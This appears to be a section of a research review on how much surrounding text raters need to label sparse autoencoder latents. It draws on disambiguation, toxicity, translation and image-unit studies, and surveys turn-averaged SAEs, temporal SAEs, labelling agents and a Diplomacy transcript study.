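The oldest of these experiments comes closest to testing excerpt length. Kaplan (1955) measured how much neighbouring words narrow down a word's meaning in *An Experimental Study of Ambiguity and Context*, a reprint of a 1950 report for the RAND Corporation. He took 140 words, such as "field" and "current", from sentences in books on mathematics and science, and listed ten possible senses for each. On average, 5.6 were real senses and the rest were decoys.

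Seven readers first ticked the senses that each word could have on its own. They then saw the word with part or all of its sentence, and ticked the senses that still seemed possible. No reader saw the same word in more than one context. The table gives the number of senses ticked in context as a percentage of the number the same reader had ticked for the word alone, so a lower figure means that the context ruled out more:

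| Context | All seven readers | Three most accurate | Three least accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word before | 75% | 59% | 109% |
| One word after | 57% | 51% | 67% |
| One word on each side | 47% | 46% | 58% |
| Two words before | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Two words after | 56% | 52% | 63% |
| Two words on each side | 44% | 36% | 60% |
| Whole sentence | 47% | 26% | 76% |

On average, two words on each side of an ambiguous word helped about as much as the whole sentence. In *Disambiguation by short contexts*, Choueka and Lusignan (1985) confirmed that two-word contexts are highly reliable and found that one-word contexts are reliable in about eight cases out of ten.

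However, readers differed in ways the average doesn't show. The most accurate readers ruled out more senses when they had the whole sentence, while the least accurate ruled out fewer. Kaplan measured accuracy by checking the senses readers ticked for the words alone against a dictionary. He had no such check for words in context, so a low figure there shows that a reader ruled out many senses, some of which may have been right.

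Higinbotham (1990), in *Semantic Cooccurrence Networks and the Automatic Resolution of Lexical Ambiguity*, found it odd that these results made people optimistic. Even under the best conditions, readers still had one and a half to two possible senses per word, and a computer that did equally well would choose correctly only 50% to 67% of the time. Kaplan's sample also favoured short contexts, because it left out sentences full of symbols that readers could interpret only with specialist knowledge or a long stretch of text.

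Word order matters as well as the number of words. In *Towards Building Contextual Representations of Word Senses Using Statistical Models*, Leacock, Towell and Voorhees had 36 students choose among three senses of "line" in passages that were usually two sentences long. The students were right 98% of the time when they read the original sentences, but only about 70% of the time when they saw the words listed in reverse alphabetical order, which preserves the topic but destroys the phrasing. Half of the passages were ones that three computer programs had all got wrong, so the lists were probably harder than average.

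Computer programs can use more distant words than people seem to need. Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Using Bilingual Materials to Develop Word Sense Disambiguation Methods*, built a program that chose between two senses of a word, such as "duty" meaning a tax or an obligation. It was right 86% of the time when given six words on each side and 90% when given fifty. It did better than chance when given only ten words, taken from 10,000 words away. The text came from Canadian parliamentary debates, which can stay on one subject for a long time, so these results may not hold for other text.

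These results suggest that raters need very little text for latents that respond to one sense of a word, such as a latent that fires on "bank" only when it means the side of a river. The nine-token display of Bricken and colleagues has about three words on each side of the highlighted one, more than most of Kaplan's readers needed. His whole sentences were 15 to 40 words long, or about 20 to 53 tokens, so his experiment didn't test anything as long as a 256-token excerpt. His finding that one word after helps more than one word before doesn't apply to latents, because later words can't make a latent fire.

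The biggest difference is that these readers were given the possible answers. A rater who sees "bank" in several excerpts may recognise the riverside sense and still not know whether the latent depends on it. The latent might respond to "bank" after an adjective, or to any noun in travel writing.

A rough calculation shows how much a list helps. Suppose each excerpt rules out half of the wrong answers that remain. If there are $N$ possible answers, the expected number of wrong ones left after $n$ excerpts is

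$$\frac{N - 1}{2^n}$$

Suppose each excerpt rules out about half of the remaining wrong answers. With ten possible answers, the expected number of wrong answers left falls below one after four excerpts. With 10,000 possible labels, it takes 14. The rater also has to think of the right label, and ruling out wrong ones doesn't guarantee that. But a rater can compare many excerpts for the same latent, while Kaplan's readers saw each word in only one context.

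### Comments and translations

Surrounding text usually makes little difference to judgements about whole passages, but occasionally it reverses them. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) tested this on 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group of crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of the discussion. Another group judged the same comments but also saw the discussion's title and the preceding comment. For example, "Great argument!" is hard to judge without knowing that the previous comment called someone "inherently stupid".

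The researchers averaged three judgements per comment in each group. The label changed for 13 of the 250 comments (5.2%). Nine became toxic in context and four became non-toxic. Some of these changes may be ordinary disagreement between raters, since no second group repeated the test without context. Even if context had no overall effect, nine or more of 13 changes would be towards toxic about 13% of the time.

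A larger experiment gives better evidence of an overall effect. Crowdworkers labelled 10,000 comments without context and another 10,000 with it. They called 0.6% of the first set toxic and 1.5% of the second. Because no comment was labelled both ways, the results don't show how many labels context would have changed.

In preliminary trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the preceding conversation, but the workers tended to ignore all of it. The researchers then showed only one preceding comment and asked whether it was more, less or equally toxic, so that workers had to read it. People rating latents might likewise read only the highlighted words in a long excerpt. A study could then find no benefit from longer excerpts because the raters had not read the extra text.

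Translation researchers found a larger effect. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare human and machine translations of Chinese news articles. Some judged adequacy, which is how well the translation conveys the original, and others judged only whether the English was good. The table shows how often they preferred the human translation, leaving out ties:

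| Question | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Quality of the English | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

For adequacy, the translators had no clear preference when they saw single sentences, but preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. The rise of 13 percentage points is about 2.5 times its standard error if the ratings are independent. The rise for English quality is only 1.4 times its standard error and could be due to chance.

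Some translation errors can't be seen in a single sentence. In a six-sentence article about an app, the machine translation gave the app three different names, each of which could seem correct on its own. But the articles averaged about eight sentences, so translators who judged whole articles also had about eight times as much translation to judge as those who judged single sentences, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of context from that of having more material to compare. The comparison of 16-, 32- and 64-token excerpts for SAE labels probably has a similar problem, since the test excerpts got longer along with the labelling excerpts.

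Castilho, Popović and Way (2020), in *On Context Span Needed for Machine Translation Evaluation*, asked people whether they could confidently translate 300 English sentences, each shown on its own, into one of 18 languages. The sentences came from reviews, subtitles and *Alice in Wonderland*. For about a third of them, more than 40% of the participants said no. The researchers then showed 95 of these again with the two preceding sentences. For 22 of the 95, more than 40% still said no.

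More text would not have helped with some of the 22. About 42% of the reasons people gave for them were unfamiliar words or faults in the English. The researchers also looked closely at Portuguese and Serbian, and found that one or two preceding sentences resolved only 30% to 60% of the problems. Between 5% and 15% of the sentences needed up to ten preceding sentences, and 5% to 25% needed up to ten following ones. Another 10% to 20% of the problems needed information about the whole document or something outside the text, such as a film character's gender. Castilho's *How much context span is enough?* (2022) analysed 60 documents translated into Portuguese and also found that the shortest context that resolves a problem can be in different places in the document.

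These distances are long compared with the excerpts people see when they rate latents. The sentences from *Alice in Wonderland* average about 24 words, so two sentences are roughly 63 tokens and ten are roughly 316. A 32-token excerpt with the activating token in the middle shows only about half a sentence of preceding text.

If latents are like comments and translations, longer excerpts would change the labels of only a minority of them. An average over all latents could then show almost no effect, as it might have in the model comparison. We probably can't guess the size of that minority from these studies. The changes in 5% of comments and the difficulties with a third of sentences reflect the material and the question, and both are different for latents.

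Raters of latents also have an advantage over translators because they see many excerpts for each latent. If three-quarters of the excerpts include the cue, a rater can probably work out the pattern and ignore the other excerpts, while a translator has to translate every sentence.

But translators often know when something is missing. A translator who reads "I put it in my car" will look for what "it" refers to, because in many languages the pronoun depends on the noun's gender. A rater who sees "motion" highlighted in a series of legal passages has no reason to suspect that the latent fires only in court transcripts. Letting raters ask for more text when they feel they need it could therefore fail for the latents where the extra text matters most.

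### Reference images for units in image models

Experiments on image models are closer to interpreting latents, because people have to work out what a unit responds to without a list of possible answers. Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference images that strongly activate a group of units in an image-recognition network, then tested whether they could predict the group's response to other images. Some reference images were photographs, and others were feature visualisations, which are synthetic images made to produce a strong response.

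With synthetic reference images, people were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with natural images. With a single synthetic image, accuracy was only 65%, and people again did better with natural images. If we correct for guessing as in the intruder task, but with two possible answers instead of five, people recognised the pattern in 64% of trials with the full set of synthetic images and 30% with one.

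Borowski's comparison of one reference image with several is evidence for showing several excerpts, but it doesn't test whether longer excerpts help. Lengthening the excerpts would correspond to showing more of each image. A researcher could test this by cropping the photographs to the small area that produces the strongest response, then widening the crop.

It also doesn't show how many excerpts are enough. Increasing the number from 10 to 40 improved model-written SAE labels only slightly, so the first few excerpts may help most, and showing only one or two would be risky.

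*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) asked people to predict how a unit's activation would change when the researchers covered part of an image, such as a dog's head. People were right 68% of the time with synthetic reference images and 60% with no reference images. They did about as well with other kinds of reference as with the synthetic ones. The study covered part of the test image but left the references whole, so it didn't test how much of each reference people need.

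The group without references is a useful control because it shows how much people can infer from the test image alone. Without it, the whole difference between 68% accuracy and guessing might be credited to the references, which added only about eight percentage points. A study of latents could use raters who see only the highlighted tokens as a similar control. If they did as well as raters who saw 32-token excerpts, the surrounding text would be adding nothing that the test could measure.

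*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), the third large experiment of this kind, varied the model instead of the display. It compared nine image models using two interpretability methods and reported no improvement from larger models or larger training sets. The newest models seemed less interpretable than older ones. If the same is true of language models, raters can't count on latents in larger models being easier to recognise from excerpts of the same length. The result may not apply to SAE latents in language models, though, because the experiment tested image models and SAEs are meant to produce units that are easier to interpret than the model's own units.

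A person can see most of a photograph at a glance, including the surroundings of the part that matters, but a longer text excerpt takes longer to read. Even if wider crops helped people interpret image units, longer excerpts might help less, because some raters would not read them.

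## What can be shown instead of a longer excerpt?

If raters skip the extra text in a long excerpt, researchers can try to present the distant information in another form. They can train latents that describe a whole span of text, so that raters read a label such as "investment advice" instead of many pages. They can also keep ordinary latents, write short test texts, and run them through the language model to see which ones make a latent fire. Language models did nearly all the judging in this work. The main exception is a study in which people used latents from long game transcripts, with mixed results.

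### Averaging over a whole turn

An ordinary SAE receives one activation vector per token. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained one that receives a single vector for each turn of a conversation, meaning everything the user or the chatbot says before the other replies. If turn $T$ has $|T|$ tokens with activation vectors $x_t$, the input is their average:

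$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

The SAE then learns to reconstruct $\bar{x}$ in the usual way.

Averaging the vectors in a turn removes most of what differs between tokens. Suppose each vector is the sum of a part shared across the turn, such as its topic, and a part specific to the token. If the token-specific parts are independent, averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the token-specific parts by the number of tokens. The chatbot turns in Der and colleagues' test set have an average of 168 tokens, so about 0.6% of that variance would remain. In real text, neighbouring tokens are related, so more of it remains.

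The SAE was trained on turn-averaged activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. It has 32,768 latents, of which about 128 are active per turn. One pass through the data gave 1.58 million turn averages, compared with 266 million tokens for the ordinary SAE trained alongside it. On a 168-token turn, the ordinary SAE produces about 21,500 activations to interpret.

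In one example, the chatbot wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The turn-averaged SAE has an active latent labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the ordinary SAE's top latents are about digits and arithmetic, not the mistake. The label may be too specific, because if the chatbots in the data usually get these puzzles wrong, a latent for the puzzle itself would have the same top examples. Testing the latent on correct answers to similar puzzles would show whether it responds to the mistake or just to the puzzle.

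Claude wrote the labels. For each turn-averaged latent, it read the 25 turns with the highest activations, each shown with one number and no highlighted tokens. At 168 tokens a turn, that is about 4,200 tokens, over three times as many as in 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. Labelling a turn-averaged latent therefore takes more reading, but the labels save reading later, when someone uses them to find out what a long text contains.

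To test the labels, Der and colleagues had Claude summarise 2,000 turns under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and intended audience. A judge model saw two lists of labels for the same turn and chose the one that covered the summary more completely. In a separate test, the judge had to match a list of labels to the right turn out of ten. The table also gives the reconstruction error, scaled so that an SAE that always output zeros would score 1:

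| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens | Coverage comparisons won | Matched to the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 | 87.9% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 | 67.0% | 95.0% |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 | 31.5% | 70.6% |

The turn-averaged SAE gives the fullest description of a turn but loses detail about single tokens. It reconstructs single tokens worse than outputting zeros would, and its labels are less useful for telling texts apart, because a text is easiest to recognise from a few unusual words.

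The nested SAE is meant to keep both kinds of information. Half of its latents are trained to reconstruct the turn average, and the full set is trained to reconstruct each token. It does both almost as accurately as the specialised SAEs, but its labels did worst in the two tests. About 99% of the latents in its lists came from the turn-level half, so in practice the judge was evaluating a turn-averaged SAE of half the size.

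The 87.9% coverage result is less secure than it looks. Der and colleagues told Claude not to quote or paraphrase the turn when summarizing it, so a label about a particular word had little to match. The judge's choices also depended on the format of the question. In a separate check, the turn-averaged SAE won 83.1% of comparisons, but only 49.1% when the researchers supplied the opening of the judge's answer. When they used embeddings instead of a judge, the turn-averaged SAE scored slightly higher than the ordinary SAE, 0.663 to 0.647.

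The method also runs on much longer text, since an average has the same number of entries however long the span is. Der and colleagues took about 50 documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, treated each as a single turn, and reported on two. For a financial document of 26,920 tokens, the turn-averaged SAE had active latents for stocks, investment funds and macroeconomics, while the ordinary SAE missed macroeconomics. For a 30,023-token paper on drawing grass in 3D scenes, only the turn-averaged SAE and the nested one had active latents for computer graphics. All three also had active latents for deep learning, which seems unrelated to rendering blades of grass as geometric objects. Der and colleagues chose the documents and judged the lists themselves, so these results illustrate the method more than they test it.

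Averaging suits latents for a topic, such as the one for pets, because evidence of the topic is spread through the text. But it would hide a cue that occurs only once. In a 30,000-token document, a 30-token sentence has a weight of 0.1% in the average, and a single earlier "blackboard" would have almost no effect on it.

For cues like that, showing where the information came from may help more. Der and colleagues also estimated how much the latents active in one part of a conversation affect those in a later part. They used a set of instructions with 12 unrelated paragraphs and asked eight questions, each relevant to one paragraph. In all eight cases, the relevant paragraph's share of the influence was higher than for a neutral question. A page for raters could name the paragraph that contributed most and leave out the others. But the increases were only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, and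 the ordinary SAE did equally well, with increases of 0.4 to 1.9 points.

### Latents that change slowly

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept one vector per token but trained some of the latents to change little from one token to the next. They set aside 20% of the latents as high-level. These have to reconstruct the vector as well as they can on their own, and the other 80% fill in what is missing. An extra term in the training loss applies only to the high-level latents:

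$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\, s\bigl(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\, s\bigl(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\bigr)}$$

Here $z_t^{(i)}$ holds the high-level latents at one token, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ holds those at the token before it, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The batch contains $N$ such pairs. The loss falls when neighbouring tokens have similar latents and rises when a token's latents resemble those from other pairs. The penalty for resembling other pairs stops the SAE from keeping every latent constant. A second term of the same form swaps the roles of the two tokens.

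Highlighting the tokens where a latent is active could help a rater even with short excerpts. If a topic latent stays active through a whole passage, most of the tokens in a 32-token excerpt are highlighted, and the rater can see that no single word is responsible. But the excerpt may still leave out the words that would identify the topic.

Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, then trained simple classifiers on the latents using tokens from exam questions. These classifiers were much better than ones trained on two standard SAE designs at identifying which question a token came from and the question's subject, and about equally good at identifying parts of speech. But the temporal SAE's labels were no better. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote and scored the labels, all three designs averaged 0.83 on Gemma, while on Pythia the temporal SAE averaged 0.81 and the standard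 designs 0.83 and 0.85.

Excerpt length might explain this. Bhalla and colleagues scored the labels with SAEBench, and Jin and colleagues used excerpts of about 21 tokens with the same benchmark. If Bhalla and colleagues' excerpts were as short, neither the explainer nor the scorer had enough text to benefit from a latent that follows a subject through a passage.

The trade-off with token-level detail appears here too. In one variant for Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one up to 24 positions back instead of with its neighbour. Accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11, while accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10.

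Slow latents can also mislead raters. When the researchers joined four unrelated texts, some latents kept firing after their own text had ended. A rater who saw an excerpt from the next text would look for the cause there instead of in the earlier text.

In another analysis, the researchers compared chatbot responses that people had preferred with ones they had rejected. Latents labelled "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases" were more active in the rejected responses, but the labels seemed irrelevant to why people had rejected them. After reading the responses, the researchers realised that the rejected ones were longer, averaging 49 tokens compared with 38. The latents reflected a real pattern across whole responses, but the labels alone would not have revealed it.

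### Separating what the context predicts

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the problem to the way researchers train SAEs. The penalty on active latents is a sum over tokens. Mathematically, this amounts to assuming that the latents $z_1, \ldots, z_T$ at different positions are independent:

$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

A language model's activations at different positions in a text are far from independent. Lubana and colleagues found that the previous 500 activations can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 random directions would account for about a quarter of the variance of a vector with 2,000 entries, and the researchers plot a baseline for comparison. They also found that activations become more complex as a text goes on, while standard SAEs are built on the assumption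 that about the same number of latents is enough at every position.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector in two:

$$x_t = x_t^{\text{pred}} + x_t^{\text{novel}}$$

An attention mechanism uses the earlier tokens to compute a direction, and the predictable part is the projection of $x_t$ onto it. The novel part is the remainder, which is orthogonal to the predictable part, and only the novel part has to be sparse. For the word "motion" in a court transcript, the predictable part might encode that the text is a transcript, and the novel part what the word itself adds.

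According to Lubana and colleagues, the predictable part divides stories into events, follows the exchange between user and assistant, and correctly parses garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical structure. The novel part works with the same automated labelling methods as SAE latents. They list no test on people among their contributions.

The split might make the novel part easier for a rater to label from short excerpts, since less of it depends on distant text. The information from distant text would then be in the predictable part, which Lubana and colleagues study as a path that moves smoothly as the text goes on. Such a path could show a rater where a story changes scene, but someone would still have to read the story to say what the scenes are.

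### Testing a guess on short texts

A rater who reads excerpts can use only the text the researchers collected, but an agent (a language model that plans and runs its own experiments) can write new text to test a specific guess.

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 explain latents and test its explanations. GPT-5 starts from ten strongly activating texts on Neuronpedia and writes four possible explanations of the latent. For each one, it writes a test text, which the system runs through the language model and the SAE to measure the latent's activation. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries a different test. When it reviews the results and asks for more tests, its instructions call for sentences of three to ten words.

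Neuronpedia labeled one latent in Qwen3-4B as being about English negative contractions with "n't". The latent did not activate on "won't" or "don't" in tests, so the agent narrowed the label to "can't". A latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. It did not fire on "He turned the lock on the door."

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with Neuronpedia's for 120 latents, ten from each of four layers in three models. In one test, a model wrote new sentences from the label alone, and a sentence counted as a success if it raised the latent above half its highest activation in the original examples. The other test was simulation on held-out text. Averaged over the 12 layers, the scores were:

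| Test | Neuronpedia labels | SAGE labels |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences that activate the latent | 30% | 59% |
| Correlation in simulation | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The labels improved much more on the first test, which resembles how SAGE refines a label. They improved only a little on ordinary text, where a rater would encounter the latent. Neither test involved people.

The agent in *From Input to Output*, called DAFI, can start without any collected examples by trying every token in the vocabulary in its short templates. For a latent in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the first template was just the marker that begins every text, followed by the token. None of the 255,994 tokens produced any activation. The agent then put "Despite" in front of the token:

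| Text before the token | Tokens tried | Tokens that activated the latent | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 255,994 | 0 | 0 |
| "Despite" | 50,000, at random | 4 | 7.75 |
| "Despite" | 255,994 | 39 | 9.75 |

The words that activated the latent most strongly included "soundness" and "flawless", and "reassurance" also activated it, so the latent may respond to something good that the sentence is about to discount. Since both full scans used the same vocabulary, "Despite" must have made the difference. The agent's final label passed all its tests, both on texts that should activate the latent and on similar texts that should not. But the cue was only one token back, so any ordinary excerpt would have included it. The example shows how an agent can recover when its first test doesn't activate the latent, but not that it can find a cue 150 tokens away.

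On 100 latents, DAFI's descriptions of what activates a latent scored 88.5% when it started from these scans and 91.4% when it started from Neuronpedia's examples. It requested further scans for only five latents, all in layer 18. This suggests that a short text can activate most latents in this model, although it may not do so for the same reason as ordinary text. SAGE scored 78.3% on the same measure, but DAFI probably has an advantage because it uses that measure as feedback while it works.

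DAFI also amplifies the latent and records which output words become more likely. One latent fires on "tourism" and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Among 215 latents with good descriptions of both what activated them and what they promoted, the two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7%. No excerpt, however long, would show a rater this difference.

Two researchers with SAE experience rated DAFI's explanations of how the two sides of each latent are connected, for 40 latents. Their ratings correlated with the automated score at 0.81 and 0.78. This is evidence that experts tend to find plausible the explanations that the scoring model rates highly, but the researchers did not use the explanations to predict anything.

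For now, agents need a lot of compute. DAFI used about 758,000 tokens of language-model text per latent, nearly 600 times as many as in 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. That is practical for a few important latents, but an SAE with 131,000 latents would require about 100 billion tokens.

### Two texts that differ in one cue

The tests of "can't" and "won't" work because the texts are nearly identical. Suppose a latent fires on the last word of a 256-token passage. Any of the earlier words could be responsible, alone or in combination, and reading the passage more carefully doesn't settle which. If a researcher replaces one earlier word $c$ with another word $c'$ and leaves everything else as it was, then the difference

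$$\Delta = g_i(\ldots, c, \ldots, t_k) - g_i(\ldots, c', \ldots, t_k)$$

can only be due to that word. If a single word is responsible, the researcher can find it by replacing half of the remaining candidates at a time, which takes about eight runs for 255 earlier tokens.

For the "board" latent, the rater would need to see only the pair of texts that Kissane and colleagues tested, not the search. In that pair, "chalk" appears with and without an earlier mention of a chalkboard. A pair of ten-word sentences is about 27 tokens, so the earlier reading budget of 1,280 tokens would hold nearly 50 pairs. Each pair also includes its own hard negative, which makes it difficult to write a label that is too broad.

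Pairs work less well when the cue is the character of a whole document. A court transcript has speakers' names in capitals, questions and answers, numbered lines and legal vocabulary. Suppose the "motion" latent fires when a text has at least three of ten such signs. In a real transcript with all ten, the latent still fires after any one is removed, so a series of pairs would suggest that none of them matters. A short sentence such as "The judge denied the motion" has perhaps one of the signs, so the latent would not fire. An agent that had correctly guessed "legal proceedings" might then reject that guess.

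A researcher could instead keep the final sentence the same and vary the document before it. The sentence could follow a real trial transcript in one text and a news report of the trial in the other. If the latent fires only after the transcript, the rater needs to see only the sentence and the two document types. This would show that the document type matters, but not which cues in the document the model relies on. The researcher also has to suspect that document type matters before running the test.

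### Latents from 50,000-token game transcripts

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can use latents from very long text. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, alliances and betrayal, and wanted to know how the model's behaviour changed during training. The transcript of one game is about 50,000 tokens long.

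A different model, Gemma 3 27B, read the transcripts in overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens, so the latents of its existing SAE, 262,000 in all, could not respond to anything further back than that. To cover longer spans, each latent's activations were combined over a whole transcript, and the result was checked for a rise or fall during training. A language model labelled the latents that changed most and grouped those with similar labels. One group, for example, covered the trained model's habit of speaking as Napoleon or an emperor. For comparison, language models produced another set of hypotheses by summarising the transcripts in stages.

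Three developers of the game environment rated 54 hypotheses, each with three examples, without knowing how the researchers had produced them. The table gives the share of "yes" ratings:

| Source of the hypothesis | Worth exploring further | Clear and easy to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% |
| Groups of latents | 85% | 83% |
| Single latents | 63% | 72% |

The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses helped people tell which of two 250-token samples came from early in training and which from late. Participants answered some questions without help and others with a hypothesis, such as that the model issues more ultimatums as training goes on. The 32 participants gave 277 responses.

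Without a hypothesis, accuracy was 48%, about the same as guessing. It was higher with seven of the 12 groups of latents, but with only one of the six hypotheses from summaries. Accuracy was 100% with the best group, about dividing the map into spheres of influence, and 20% with the worst, about negotiating in foreign languages. Averaged over hypotheses, it was 57% with the groups of latents and 32% with the summaries.

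If half of the responses came with a hypothesis, each hypothesis had only about eight responses. Someone guessing would get at least six of eight right about one time in seven, so the figures for individual hypotheses are unreliable. The spread from 0% to 100% is still wider than guessing would usually produce, so some hypotheses probably helped and others did harm.

The developers rated the hypotheses from summaries highest, but the participants found them the least useful. The two groups did different tasks and were made up of different people, but the result is still a reason not to treat a rating of interpretability as proof that people can apply a label. Language models were also a poor guide to what people could do. When models answered the same kind of question, 26 of 29 groups of latents significantly improved their accuracy.

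Yan and colleagues suspect that the samples were too short, especially for the hypotheses from summaries. For instance, a tendency to take more risks may be visible over a whole game but not in 250 tokens. In several of the pairs for foreign-language negotiation, neither sample contained any such negotiation. Samples of 250 tokens are almost eight times as long as the excerpts in most labelling studies, but they may still have been too short for these behaviours. The researchers did not try other lengths, so they could not check this.

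The researchers learned more from graphs than the participants did from samples. One of their two training runs had failed to improve, so they plotted latents from both runs over time. One latent began to differ between the runs at step 6, three steps before the rewards did. The text where it fired showed that it tracked the command that ends a phase of the game, which the failing model had never learned to use properly. With the graph, they could pick out the few passages to read from thousands of transcripts.
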